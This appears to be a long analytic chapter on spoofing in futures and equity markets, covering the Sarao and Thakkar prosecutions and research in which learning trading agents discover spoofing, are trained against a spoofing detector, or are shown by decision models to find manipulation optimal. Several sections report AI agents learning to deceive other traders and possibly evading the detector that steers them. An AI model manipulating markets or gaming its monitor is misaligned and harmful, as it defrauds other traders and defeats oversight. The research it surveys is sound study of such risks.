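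Sarao agreed to forfeit the \$12.87 million he had gained. In the CFTC's case, he also faced a civil penalty of about \$25.7 million, twice that gain, and the court permanently barred him from trading (CFTC, *Release Number 7486-16*, 2016).

The plea agreement included an estimated range of 78 to 97 months in prison under the federal sentencing guidelines and postponed sentencing until Sarao had finished cooperating with the government. On 28 January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked her not to send him back to prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that they cited his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats.

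The London Economic reports that both sides also told the court that Sarao was autistic and had regarded trading as a video game played for points. Kendall accepted that he may have seen it that way but said this did not make what happened on 6 May any less serious, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. Coscia, who went to trial over a much smaller profit, had received three years. The difference between their sentences has more to do with Sarao's cooperation than with how serious the courts considered each scheme.

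### The case against Jitesh Thakkar

As part of his cooperation, Sarao testified for the government at the trial of Jitesh Thakkar, whose Chicago firm, Edge Financial Technologies, had written software for him. Thakkar had served on a CFTC advisory subcommittee on automated and high-frequency trading. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and two of spoofing, for sell orders that Sarao had placed on two days in 2013.

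The charges centred on a function that Sarao called "back of the book". When a trader increases the size of an order, the order moves to the back of the queue at that price. Sarao wanted software that would add one contract to his order whenever another trader joined the queue behind it, to keep his order last. He could then post a large order at or near the best price, where other traders were most likely to react to it, and everyone else's orders at that price would be filled before his.

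Sarao described the function in an email to Thakkar in October 2011. He wrote that an earlier version had started to "look a little strange" because the size of the order kept changing by one, so he wanted the function to respond only when someone placed an order for more than about 20 contracts. Thakkar sent back notes and questions, including one about when the software should delete an order that had partly filled. Thakkar had a working version by November. A consulting agreement that he sent in January 2012 contained a note that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit on the join orders", a type of order that could use the function.

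Sarao used the function from January 2012 to October 2013 and made more than \$1 million with it. He paid Thakkar's firm at least \$24,200. In December 2014 Thakkar complained that he had done the work cheaply because Sarao was supposed to help him sell the software to other traders.

At the trial in Chicago, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy on 4 April 2019, before the jury had considered any of the charges. A conspiracy requires an agreement, and Sarao, a government witness, had denied that there was one. FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of spoofing secures partial acquittal* notes that he was testifying under a deal that offered him a recommendation for a lower sentence. The deal gave him a strong reason to help the prosecution, which makes his denial more persuasive.

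The jury considered the two spoofing counts only on the theory that Thakkar had aided and abetted Sarao. Ten of the 12 jurors favoured acquittal, but they could not all agree, and the judge declared a mistrial on 9 April. Later that month the government decided not to try him again, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

That ended the criminal case, but the CFTC had also sued Thakkar and his firm for aiding and abetting. In a civil case the agency only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment* (2019) reports that on 11 September 2019 Judge Andrea Wood refused the defendants' request to decide the case in their favour without a trial. She called the request premature and left them free to make it again.

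### What a toolmaker has to know

The aiding-and-abetting counts depended on whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use the software to spoof. The prosecution's best evidence was probably the function itself. A trader who wants an order to fill normally values a place near the front of the queue, so paying for software that gives it up is odd. Thakkar's draft agreement stated that Sarao did not want those orders hit, and Sarao had told Thakkar that he was worried about how the orders looked. The indictment also cites communications and documents from early 2012 in which Thakkar discussed trading and the crime of spoofing, so he apparently knew that spoofing was a crime.

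But spoofing depends on an intent to cancel, and the back-of-the-book function didn't cancel anything. A trader might accept being last in line and still leave the order there to trade. The software could also delete partly filled orders, which makes it more like Coscia's program, but Sarao still decided whether to place an order and withdraw it. His emails to Thakkar quoted in the indictment don't use the word "spoof". Thakkar told the FBI he had never agreed to help with spoofing, and the government alleged that he was paid a fee for his work, not a share of Sarao's profits. Thakkar hoped to sell the program to other traders, but his motive is ambiguous. He may have thought he had built an ordinary trading tool, or he may have known that other spoofers would pay for it.

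A column in WatersTechnology, *The Jitesh Thakkar Case*, argues that prosecuting developers will have a chilling effect on the financial technology industry. Lawyers at Thompson Hine, writing in Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, advise people who provide technical services to traders to be ready to defend themselves if a client misbehaves. The outcome gives developers only limited comfort, because a hung jury sets no precedent and the judge threw out the conspiracy count for lack of evidence of an agreement, without ruling that programmers are exempt.

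In 2009, Sarao wrote in emails to his first programmer that he wanted to spoof the market, and complained that other traders were hitting his spoofs. A programmer who reads that and keeps improving the software can hardly claim to have misunderstood its purpose. Coscia's programmer had likewise heard him ask for a decoy. The case against Thakkar lacked this kind of evidence. He received a technical specification, and prosecutors had to ask the jury to infer the purpose from it. That inference becomes harder as the tool becomes more general.

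## A profit-seeking Q-learning trader that found spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College in Maine, examined whether a developer who didn't want to manipulate the market could still end up with a trading program that spoofed, and whether changing the training could prevent it. Nobody gave the program a specification from which a jury could have inferred an intent to manipulate.

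### The market and a hand-written spoofer

*ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) introduced the open-source market simulator used in the experiment. It was meant for AI research, at a time when trading firms kept such simulators for their own use. Byrd filled the market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and ten order-imbalance traders. Messages from the imbalance traders took between 21 and 399 microseconds to reach the exchange, while those from the trader under study took 33 nanoseconds. Because it was more than 600 times faster than any of the imbalance traders, it could place a false bid much more safely than a real spoofer could.

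Before training any agents, Byrd wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought stock and then used false bids to help sell it, moving the bids whenever the market moved. He varied the size of the false bids and their distance from the best price over 1,160 simulated trading days. The spoofer made money at every setting. Larger false bids hurt the imbalance traders more, up to a limit, but distance made no difference within the range he tested. The other two groups of traders did slightly better when a spoofer was present. Byrd presumes that the imbalance traders had been exploiting these groups and no longer could.

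### A detector trained on one spoofer

Byrd then used these simulations to train a spoofing detector. He recorded the orders and cancellations that each trader sent to the exchange and cut each trader's record into runs of 20. That gave him about 2.6 million runs, of which 84,666, or 3.2 per cent, came from the spoofer. A neural network learned to score each run from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that it looked like the spoofer's trading.

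He tried four facts about each action: whether it was an order or a cancellation, whether it was on the buy or sell side, its price relative to the best price, and its quantity. The first two worked so well that he dropped the others. The version he chose missed one of the spoofer's runs and wrongly flagged 36 from other traders, out of the roughly 522,000 runs he had held back for testing.

The way Byrd built the test explains much of these extraordinary figures. He labelled runs by who had produced them, so the network learned to tell his own spoofer from his own background traders. He also shuffled the runs before dividing them, so the training and test examples came from the same programs on the same simulated days. Knowing only which actions were cancellations was enough to identify nearly all the spoofer's runs. Cancellations would be far less informative on a real exchange, where honest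 traders cancel most of their limit orders.

The detector also has no information about order size, so it can't make the comparison between large and small orders that counted heavily against Coscia. Byrd lists no dedicated market maker among his background traders, although market makers are the honest traders whose constant quoting and cancelling most resembles spoofing. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned detector in a different simulated market that included market makers. The detector caught every manipulative session, but it also flagged 15 per cent of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker.

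### Seven facts and six actions

The learner that replaced the hand-written spoofer had no access to the order book itself. Byrd described its situation with up to seven yes-or-no features:

- whether it held shares;
- whether it had bought them at a favourable price;
- whether buying now would cost less than the price it had observed to be reasonable;
- whether selling now would beat its profit target;
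- whether selling now would exceed the largest loss it was allowed;
- whether it had unfilled orders in the book;
- whether the market had moved since it placed them.

Seven such features allow at most 128 situations, few enough to store the Q-learning estimates in a table. The learner could choose among six actions in each situation.

| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| Aggressive entry | Buys a set quantity at the prices on offer |
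| Passive entry | Bids for a set quantity slightly below the current price |
| Exit | Sells all the shares held |
| Cancel | Withdraws all unfilled orders |
| Update passive entry | Withdraws the bid and places a new one near the current price |
| Do nothing | Waits |

The reward was the learner's profit or loss in dollars whenever it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. An unfilled bid could therefore be profitable only if it raised the price of a later sale by enough to cover that charge.

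Byrd checked in advance that this set of features and actions allowed both honest trading and spoofing by writing a fixed policy for each. Both policies made money. The honest one bought when the price looked low and sold when the profit target came within reach. The spoofing one bought in the same way, then kept a bid just below the market while it held the shares, moving the bid with the price. It sold at the profit target or the loss limit, then cancelled the bid.

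The learner did not have to invent spoofing from scratch, because Byrd knew before training that these six actions could be combined into a profitable spoofing policy. One of them, "update passive entry", performs in a single step the manoeuvre the hand-written spoofer used to keep its bids from trading. The learner could not post an ask, so it could not earn the spread as a market maker does, and once it held its set quantity of stock it had little legitimate reason to place another bid. But no part of the reward favoured bidding while holding shares, so the learner had to find through training that this sequence was profitable.

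### What the learner earned and who paid

Byrd trained each learner for ten simulated days and measured its results over ten more, in ten separate runs. The table's last column gives the average daily result for the imbalance traders except the one closest to the exchange, whose results he reports separately.

| Trader under study | Mean daily profit | Mean detector score | Each slower imbalance trader |
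|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed policy | \$517 | 0.000 | −\$1,654 |
| Learner unable to bid or cancel | \$405 | 0.000 | −\$1,776 |
| Spoofing fixed policy | \$48,627 | 0.842 | −\$158,853 |
| Unrestricted learner, bids for 2,500 shares | \$61,764 | 0.755 | −\$756,587 |

The unrestricted learner earned about 120 times as much as the honest policy. Its score of 0.755 is an average over all six bid sizes that Byrd tested, although he prints it beside the profit for 2,500 shares, one of the sizes at which the learner did worse.

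| Size of passive bid | Learner | Each slower imbalance trader | Fastest imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | \$23,644 | −\$118,565 | \$63,851 |
| 1,000 | \$100,450 | −\$293,520 | \$20,455 |
| 1,250 | \$119,480 | −\$499,619 | −\$73,265 |
| 1,500 | \$120,997 | −\$546,697 | −\$101,012 |
| 2,000 | \$96,195 | −\$614,292 | −\$143,260 |
| 2,500 | \$61,764 | −\$756,587 | −\$214,718 |

Above 1,500 shares, the other traders lost more and the learner made less profit. Byrd reports that the learner suffered infrequent but catastrophic losses, which he suspects occurred on days when its false bids traded by accident. Larger bids would lose more money when this happened, which could explain the falling profit, but he did not trace the individual losses.

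These figures are averages per trader. If we multiply them by the number of traders in each group, gains and losses almost exactly cancel, so we can see where the money went. With bids for 2,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about \$7.0 million a day. The learner received less than 1 per cent of that. Three-quarters went to the zero-intelligence traders and most of the rest to the value traders, who happened to be selling while the imbalance traders were paying too much. In this market, a spoofer's profit is a very poor measure of the damage it does.

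Byrd reports profits and average scores but not the learned policy itself, so we can only infer that the learner spoofed, though the evidence is good. The learner's score came close to that of the fixed policy he had written to spoof, its profit was of the same order or higher, and the losses fell on the traders who react to the balance of bids and asks. It is hard to think of an honest strategy with these six actions that would produce all three results.

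### Taking cancellation away

The learner that scored zero had only three of the six actions: buying at the prices on offer, selling, and waiting. It lost money on 5 per cent of days, by an average of \$195. Limiting the actions in this way is the simplest remedy in the paper for a developer who wants a modestly profitable trader that cannot spoof.

Its detector score of below 10⁻¹⁷ adds almost no support to that conclusion, because the detector relies on patterns of orders and cancellations, and this learner never cancelled anything. Nandi and colleagues describe a similar case in which one of their controls rejected any order that would trade against the same account's own waiting order, so the corresponding alert could never go off.

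The comparison also does not isolate the effect of cancellation, because Byrd removed passive bids at the same time. Testing a learner that could place passive bids but not cancel them would have helped separate the two effects. Its false bids would have stayed in the book after the sale, and it would eventually have had to buy the shares. We don't know whether spoofing would still have been profitable under those conditions.

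The honest fixed policy never posts a passive bid either. Both of the honest traders Byrd uses for comparison therefore only accept prices already on offer, and he gives no figure for an honest trader that leaves bids in the book and cancels them when they go stale. Real firms do this all the time, so a ban on cancelling would hurt them much more than it would hurt Byrd's honest traders.

### Two ways of training against the detector

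Byrd tried two versions of his own remedy, both of which left all six actions available to the learner and used the detector to steer it away from spoofing.

Reward shaping reduces the reward for a profitable sale according to how much the learner's recent trading resembles spoofing. If *r* is the profit, *h* the learner's last 20 orders and cancellations, and Θ(*h*) the detector's score for them, the learner receives

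$$r' = r\,[1 - \Theta(h)]$$

A \$3 profit after a run that scores 0.9 counts as only 30 cents. Losses stay as they are.

The formula can shrink the reward for spoofing to zero but can't turn it into a penalty. In the earlier worked example, posting a false bid cost 10 cents and led to a \$3 sale one step later, which made the bid worth \$2.60 after discounting. With a score of 0.9, the bid is still worth 17 cents, while selling at once is worth nothing. Selling at once becomes the better choice only when the score exceeds about 0.96. If an honest alternative were worth \$1, a score of 0.6 would be enough to make it the better choice. Shaping therefore works best where honest trading is already reasonably profitable.

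Action re-ranking leaves the rewards alone and intervenes when the learner chooses. It adds each possible action in turn to the recent history, obtains the detector's score for the result, and reduces the action's estimated value accordingly:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)\,[1-\Theta(h_a)]}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)\,[1-\Theta(h_b)]}}$$

Here *P*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, *h*ₐ is the recent history with *a* added, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. Without the terms in square brackets, this is ordinary Boltzmann exploration. Byrd took the idea from work on teaching social norms to software agents. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) describes an example from text-based games, where a language-model classifier of acceptable behaviour influences the agent's actions.

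In the worked example, a score of 0.9 cuts the chance of choosing the false bid from 93 per cent to about 56 per cent. Even a score of 1 would leave it at 50 per cent, because the bid's estimated value would then be zero, the same as selling at once. Oddly, the formula also makes an action with a negative estimate more likely to be chosen when the detector flags it, because the multiplication brings the estimate closer to zero.

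A shaped learner learns from reduced profits, while a re-ranked one still learns from the full profit of every false bid it tries. The re-ranked learner's Q-table may therefore still hold high values for spoofing, and the trader could start spoofing again if a firm switched the detector off after training.

In the simulation, both methods sharply lowered the score. The re-ranked learner averaged 0.043 and earned \$21,871 a day, while the shaped learner averaged 0.072 and earned \$19,987. The catastrophic losses disappeared, and the other traders' profits became much less volatile. Byrd concludes that the corrected learners made a respectable profit without learning to spoof, and suggests regulators could encourage or require this kind of training.

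### What a score of 0.043 leaves open

The results do not fully support that conclusion, because the re-ranked learner's financial results alone look like those of a small-scale spoofer. It earned over 40 times as much as the honest policy, and the slower imbalance traders lost \$83,964 each when trading alongside it, compared with \$1,654 alongside the honest policy. The \$83,964 loss is more than half of what they lost to the fixed policy Byrd wrote to spoof. The closest match among his other results is the unrestricted learner with bids for 750 shares, which earned \$23,644 while those traders lost \$118,565 each.

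Most of the corrected learner's \$21,871 must have come from trading that the detector scored as ordinary, not from occasional recognizable spoofing. If profit rose in proportion to the detector's score, a trader like the fixed spoofing policy would earn only about \$2,500 a day at a score of 0.043.

Some of that trading may have been honest. The corrected learner could bid below the market and buy more cheaply than a trader who always accepted the price on offer, and Byrd had expected this flexibility to be useful. A large genuine bid also tilts the order book, and imbalance traders who react to it may lose money even though nobody has deceived them. Training may instead have found a version of the false bid that differs enough from Byrd's hand-written spoofer to avoid a high score. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because they include no honest trader that posts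 bids for comparison. Counting how many of the learner's bids were filled, and how many it withdrew just after a sale, would largely settle the question, as a similar count did for Coscia.

Byrd states that he equates spoofing with a high detector score, so his conclusion depends on how good the detector is, and he acknowledges that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". This is a bigger problem for a trained agent than for a human trader who has never heard of the detector. Once the score affects what the agent earns or chooses, training favours whatever lowers the score while keeping the profit. Honest trading and manipulation that the detector misses both do this, so a low score from the same detector afterwards is weak evidence about which one the agent learned.

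*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites an experiment by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman in which a spoofer could adapt to successively better detectors but became less effective as it did. In *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), Kurshan, Balch and Byrd read the same experiment more hopefully, writing that the pressure eventually forced the spoofer to become an honest market maker. On either reading, training against a detector seems to reduce the harm. Byrd's results are consistent with this, since the imbalance traders lost far less to the corrected learners than to the unrestricted one at 2,500 shares. Even with the corrected learners, they lost about 50 times as much as they did with the honest policy.

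The 2025 paper also describes Byrd's result more cautiously than the original did, saying that the corrections significantly reduced "the appearance of such behaviors". Kurshan and colleagues propose placing a detector beside each trading model, with broader versions for the firm and the regulator. These could check for spoofing spread across several agents and test a model before it goes live. Such a test would be most useful if the detector had not been used to train the model.

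### Follow-ups since 2022

The closest thing to a replication is *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, by Byrd's student Warlick. He replaced the table of estimates with a neural network, which can take in prices directly instead of yes-or-no features. The new learner again took up spoofing when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it also often learned to profit without spoofing. Warlick suspects that it was better at inferring hidden patterns in the market. He doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, but his result suggests that the small set of features in the original experiment may have made spoofing look more inevitable than it is. He also found that detection takes far more computation when several learners share information about their trades, because an investigator has to consider them in combination. The work used the same simulator under Byrd's supervision, so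 it does not show whether the result holds in a different simulator, and no outside group seems to have repeated the experiment.

Another student, Dasgupta, looked for a different offence, front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a client's order. *Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets* compared a learning trader that could see a brokerage's unexecuted client orders with one that could not. Their results were indistinguishable. The trader with access did sometimes trade just before a client in the same direction, but Dasgupta acknowledges that this may have been coincidence. The profit goal therefore did not clearly lead the trader to front-run, even though it had the information to do so.

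Byrd later studied manipulation through words in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025). In the experiment, a learning agent traded eight stocks and an exchange-traded fund against replayed Nasdaq orders. Its policy produced two numbers, one for how much to buy or sell and one for the mood of a social-media post that a language model then wrote. A second trader read a sample of posts and bought or sold according to their mood. The learning agent's reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, and it was given no explanation of what the second number did.

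When its posts reached the other trader, the learner's average daily profit rose by about half, from \$533 to \$803, with increases for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the learner was using its posts to move prices in its favour. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for spoofing. He measured the profits on the same hour of data that the agent had trained on. They also varied so much between trials that chance could easily produce a rise of this size, which is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the trials as independent. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) describes a simulator that combines replayed orders with several kinds of background trader, including imbalance traders. It would suit a stricter repeat of the spoofing experiment.

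Nandi and colleagues had two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, trade in a simulated order book. The models were given legitimate tasks, either buying 40 lots cheaply or making a market by quoting on both sides. In 1,680 sessions, neither model triggered a spoofing or layering alert. Every alert came from a model trading with itself, when a new order matched one of its own that was still waiting. Sonnet did this in ten of 30 market-making sessions without controls, and in two of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

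The absence of spoofing alerts in Nandi and colleagues' study doesn't contradict Byrd's result. They caution that zero alerts don't prove that an agent complies with the rules, and they didn't train the models on the results of the models' trades. Byrd's learner, by contrast, had ten simulated days to learn the value of a false bid by trial and error.

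## When spoofing is the most profitable policy: two decision models

Byrd's learner had to find the value of a false bid by trial and error. A researcher who specifies how a market responds to every action can calculate the most profitable policy without training an agent. Two groups have done this for spoofing and identified the fines, fill probabilities and attitudes to risk at which it becomes the best choice, provided the market responds as they assume.

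Both groups describe trading as a Markov decision process. This model includes the states, actions and rewards that a reinforcement learner works with, and also specifies the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Value iteration uses the model to find the best policy. It starts with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly replaces that guess with the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, until the values barely change.

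### A trader with spoofing on the menu

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader in a rising futures market who wants to build up holdings of two contracts, here called A and B. Each state is a portfolio, drawn as a square on a small grid. Buying A moves the trader up, buying B moves the trader right, and selling moves the trader back.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
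|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Start | Blocked | Target |
| Bottom | – | – | – |

The blocked square represents poor liquidity: the trader wants to buy more of B, but nobody is selling at an acceptable price.

The trader has nine actions. Four are honest trades (buying or selling either contract), four are manipulative versions of those trades, and the ninth is to do nothing. A manipulative purchase of B represents a whole spoofing cycle, from placing the false sell order to buying at a better price. It also moves the block from the top row to the bottom row, which opens the direct route. The full model therefore has two copies of the grid, one for each position of the block.

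In the basic version, the outcome of every action is certain. Every trade, honest or manipulative, costs 1, reaching the target earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. From the start square, a spoofer reaches the target in two steps, while an honest trader needs four, going down, right twice and up. Spoofing is the best action in the start square and ties with honest trading in most of the others.

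Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, as if a regulator fined each one, and only honest actions remained optimal. We can reproduce the 4.53 figure by assuming that a trader who has reached the target collects the reward of 1 at every later step, which makes the target worth 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20.

| Honest steps to the target | Value |
|---|---|
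| 1 | −1 + 0.95 × 20 = 18.00 |
| 2 | −1 + 0.95 × 18.00 = 16.10 |
| 3 | −1 + 0.95 × 16.10 = 14.30 |
| 4 | −1 + 0.95 × 14.30 = 12.58 |

Spoofing leaves the trader one honest step from the target, so it is worth 0.95 × 18.00, or 17.10, minus its own cost. At a cost of 1, it is worth 16.10, compared with 12.58 for honest trading. Honest trading becomes the better choice once that cost exceeds 17.10 − 12.58, or 4.52. If the honest route took three steps instead of four, the threshold would fall to 2.81.

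The trader in this calculation pays the penalty every time. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, instead model an investor who faces an expected fine for posting false bids to sell a holding at a higher price. The investor spoofs less as the expected fine rises.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also tried making spoofing unreliable, so that it moved the block only half the time or one time in ten. This worked less well than fines, and spoofing remained among the optimal actions in some states. But nearly all of those spoofing actions were in the same direction as the honest trades that were best under fines. The market was already liquid in those states, so a manipulative purchase achieved no more than an ordinary one would.

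### Searching for orders nobody can see

The same researchers modelled pinging, in which a fast trader places orders inside the spread and cancels them almost at once to check for a large hidden order. They describe pinging as controversial but not illegal.

A pinging trader does not know which state the market is in. The researchers therefore used a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the trader receives an observation that may fit several states. One observation, for instance, fits both a state with a large hidden seller, where pinging is profitable, and a state without one, where it may lose money. The trader assigns a probability to each possible state, and these probabilities form its belief. It updates the belief after each observation and chooses the action with the best average result under that belief.

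When all actions cost the same, pinging was optimal after every observation, and honest trading was equally good after only one of them. Pinging stopped being optimal when its cost rose to 4.91. The researchers treat this increase as a higher transaction fee, because pinging is not an offence that can be fined. Making pinging's effect on liquidity uncertain also stopped it from being optimal in some situations, but not in others.

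These results explain why a trader would choose manipulation, but not how a program might discover it, because the researchers supplied spoofing and pinging as ready-made actions. They also chose the grid with this analysis in mind and acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on a more complex one. The model has no other traders, and the block moves because the researchers programmed it to, so the thresholds of 4.53 and 4.91 have no equivalent in dollars.

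A separate simulation, which used 92-day periods of closing prices for two US share indexes, has a similar limitation. Spoofing returned 7.68 per cent on average, compared with 6.85 per cent for honest trading and 5.83 per cent for buying and holding. But spoofing's advantage came from growth that followed manipulative actions, and historical prices cannot react to a false order. The difference between spoofing and honest trading was also small compared with the standard deviation of about six percentage points.

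### Seven ordinary actions

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in the November 2023 preprint *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, modelled a market maker that tries not to accumulate much stock and has no ready-made manipulative action to choose. By 2024 they had retitled the paper *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, and one of them revised the model in his doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025).

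The state has two parts. One is the market maker's inventory, which is positive if it owns stock and negative if it has sold stock it must buy back. The other is the order imbalance at the best bid and ask, simplified to three conditions: sell-heavy below −1/3, buy-heavy above +1/3, and neutral in between. At each step the market maker can

- bid for one unit at the best bid, or offer one at the best ask;
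- place a large bid or a large ask at the same prices;
- buy or sell one unit with a market order; or
- do nothing.

Every limit order expires before the next decision, so the market maker never has to cancel one. None of the seven actions is spoofing by itself. The preprint counts a sequence as spoofing when a large bid at one step is followed by an ask at the next, or a large ask is followed by a bid.

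The reward for each step is

$$u = \Delta W - \alpha q'^2$$

where Δ*W* is the change in the market maker's wealth, *q′* is its inventory after the action, and *α* measures its aversion to holding inventory. A limit order that trades earns half the spread, while a market order costs half the spread. Because the formula squares the inventory, holding two units costs four times as much as holding one.

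In the preprint, small orders don't affect the book's imbalance, which changes on its own. A large bid always makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, and a large ask always makes it sell-heavy, so each large order changes the conditions for the next order. If a market maker that owns too much stock places a large bid, buyers will be more eager to take its next ask.

The policy needs no memory of its previous order to complete the sequence. It moves from a large bid to an ask because the book is now buy-heavy. Without order imbalance in the state, a fixed rule based on inventory alone would have repeated the large bid until it traded. Omitting imbalance would be unusual, though. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey of Dutch trading firms by the country's markets regulator, which found that imbalance was a key input to the firms' algorithms.

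The paper calls this set of actions innocuous, which is only partly right. In its model, at most one unit of a large order can trade, so a large bid has the same chance of filling and the same immediate reward as a one-unit bid, and adds only the tilt. García Arenas argues from this that a market maker in the model would have no reason to use a large order except to manipulate. Real market makers have honest reasons to quote large sizes, but the designers supplied an action whose only distinctive use is manipulation, much as Byrd supplied an action for moving a bid out of reach.

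### The conditions, and six Nasdaq stocks

The main theorem gives conditions on fill probabilities, the chances that a limit order will trade before the next decision:

- asks are most likely to fill in a buy-heavy book and least likely in a sell-heavy one, and the reverse is true of bids;
- in a buy-heavy book, asks are more likely to fill than bids; and
- in a sell-heavy book, bids are more likely to fill than asks.

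When these conditions hold, the best policy includes spoofing for some range of inventory aversion if the market maker is long in a sell-heavy book or short in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book, the same is true of either a long or a short position, depending on further conditions.

Cartea and colleagues tested the conditions on Nasdaq data from April 2023 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla. They imagined a one-unit order joining the back of the queue at the best bid or ask, then checked whether later trading would have filled it. The table gives their results for two of the stocks over five seconds.

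| Order | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco ask | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Cisco bid | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Apple ask | 43.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Apple bid | 62.1% | 52.1% | 46.9% |

The conditions held for all six stocks, whether the market maker decided every five seconds, every second or every half-second. In 50 steps, a simulated market maker following the best policy completed about 37 spoofing sequences for Cisco with half-second decisions and about 25 for Amazon with five-second decisions.

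### Ten seconds in Cisco

A small example shows how fill probabilities affect the choice. Suppose a market maker holds one unwanted unit of Cisco and has two five-second decisions left, and the order book is sell-heavy. The market maker uses only limit orders to avoid paying the spread, and it stops trading if it sells the unit.

The agent's first ask has a 6.7 per cent chance of filling. If the agent leaves the book alone, the imbalance may still change before the second decision, and an ask at that step has a 9.0 per cent chance of filling. This figure is an average weighted by how often Cisco's book moved from sell-heavy to each condition. If the agent places a large bid instead, the book becomes buy-heavy and the chance is 17.7 per cent.

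| First order, then second | Chance of ending with no stock | Expected spread income |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then ask | 15.1% | 0.08 cents |
| Small bid, then ask | 7.3% | 0.14 cents |
| Large bid, then ask | 14.4% | 0.18 cents |

A market maker that cares only about getting rid of the stock does slightly better by trading honestly than by spoofing. The large bid nearly doubles the chance of selling at the second step, but it has an 18.5 per cent chance of filling first and leaving the market maker with two units. If that chance fell below 14.3 per cent, spoofing would be the better plan. Sarao reduced the same risk by keeping his false orders several ticks away from the best price.

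A market maker that cares only about income should place the large bid at either fill probability. It earns half the spread if the bid fills, and it has a better chance of earning the other half afterwards.

### Why tolerance for inventory encourages spoofing

The full model has the same pattern. For a market maker that owns stock, the best action changes in a fixed order as inventory aversion rises: a small bid, a large bid, a large ask, a small ask and finally a market order to sell, though some of these may be skipped. Above a certain level of aversion, the best policy is never to spoof while holding a position, because the risk of the large order filling is too great.

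As the spread shrinks towards zero, a market order becomes an almost free way to shed inventory, and a round trip earns almost nothing. The range of inventory aversion for which spoofing is optimal therefore disappears.

The case of the market maker that wants income also shows that a trader can place a misleading order without wanting it to go unfilled. Cartea and colleagues compared the value of the best policy after the large bid had filled with its value after the bid had not, for a market maker with two units in a sell-heavy book and five-second decisions. For Amazon, the sequence was optimal only when the market maker was better off if the bid filled. For Cisco, the same was true at low inventory aversion, but over a range of higher levels the market maker was better off if the bid did not fill.

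The 2023 preprint calls both kinds of sequence "spoofing". García Arenas reserves the word for sequences in which the market maker prefers that the large order not fill, and calls the others "manipulation for a round-trip trade". His usage is closer to the US statute, which requires an intent to cancel before execution.

### Does the tilt last?

The large bid has expired by the time the market maker places its ask. The book stays buy-heavy in the model because other traders are assumed to have added their own bids by then. Cartea and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that, when Nasdaq books are buy-heavy, new bids total more shares than new asks.

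Their figures give weaker support when we subtract the orders that left the book through cancellations or trades. By that measure, asks grew faster than bids in buy-heavy books for all six stocks, which suggests that books tend to return to balance. Buy-heavy books were still buy-heavy five seconds later 54 per cent of the time for Cisco and only 32 per cent for Apple.

The paper also considers large orders that sometimes fail to tilt the book. Its theorem still holds if a large bid leaves the book buy-heavy often enough, which means at least 50 to 80 per cent of the time for most of the stocks and 80 to 96 per cent for Cisco and Intel. Part of this condition is demanding, because an expired false bid must leave the book buy-heavy more often than an already buy-heavy book would stay that way by itself. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing might still be optimal with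 a weaker tilt. The conclusion about Nasdaq depends on how the book responds to a large order, but nobody in the study placed one and measured the response.

The fill probabilities are also fixed, but traders who keep losing money to false orders may stop reacting to them, as some did in the simulations by Wang and colleagues. García Arenas acknowledges that such changes might or might not settle into an equilibrium. He reports in his thesis that manipulation can still arise when prices have a trend, when the market maker can quote at several prices, and when more than one unit of a large order can fill.

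### Any algorithm that finds the best policy

Cartea and colleagues did not need to train an agent to reach their main result. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below one, some fixed rule that looks only at the current state does at least as well as any other strategy, even one that uses the whole trading history. Which rule is best depends only on the states, actions, probabilities and rewards. If the best rule places a large bid in one state and an ask in the next, then Q-learning, value iteration or any other algorithm that finds it will produce an agent that spoofs, whether or not the designer intended it.

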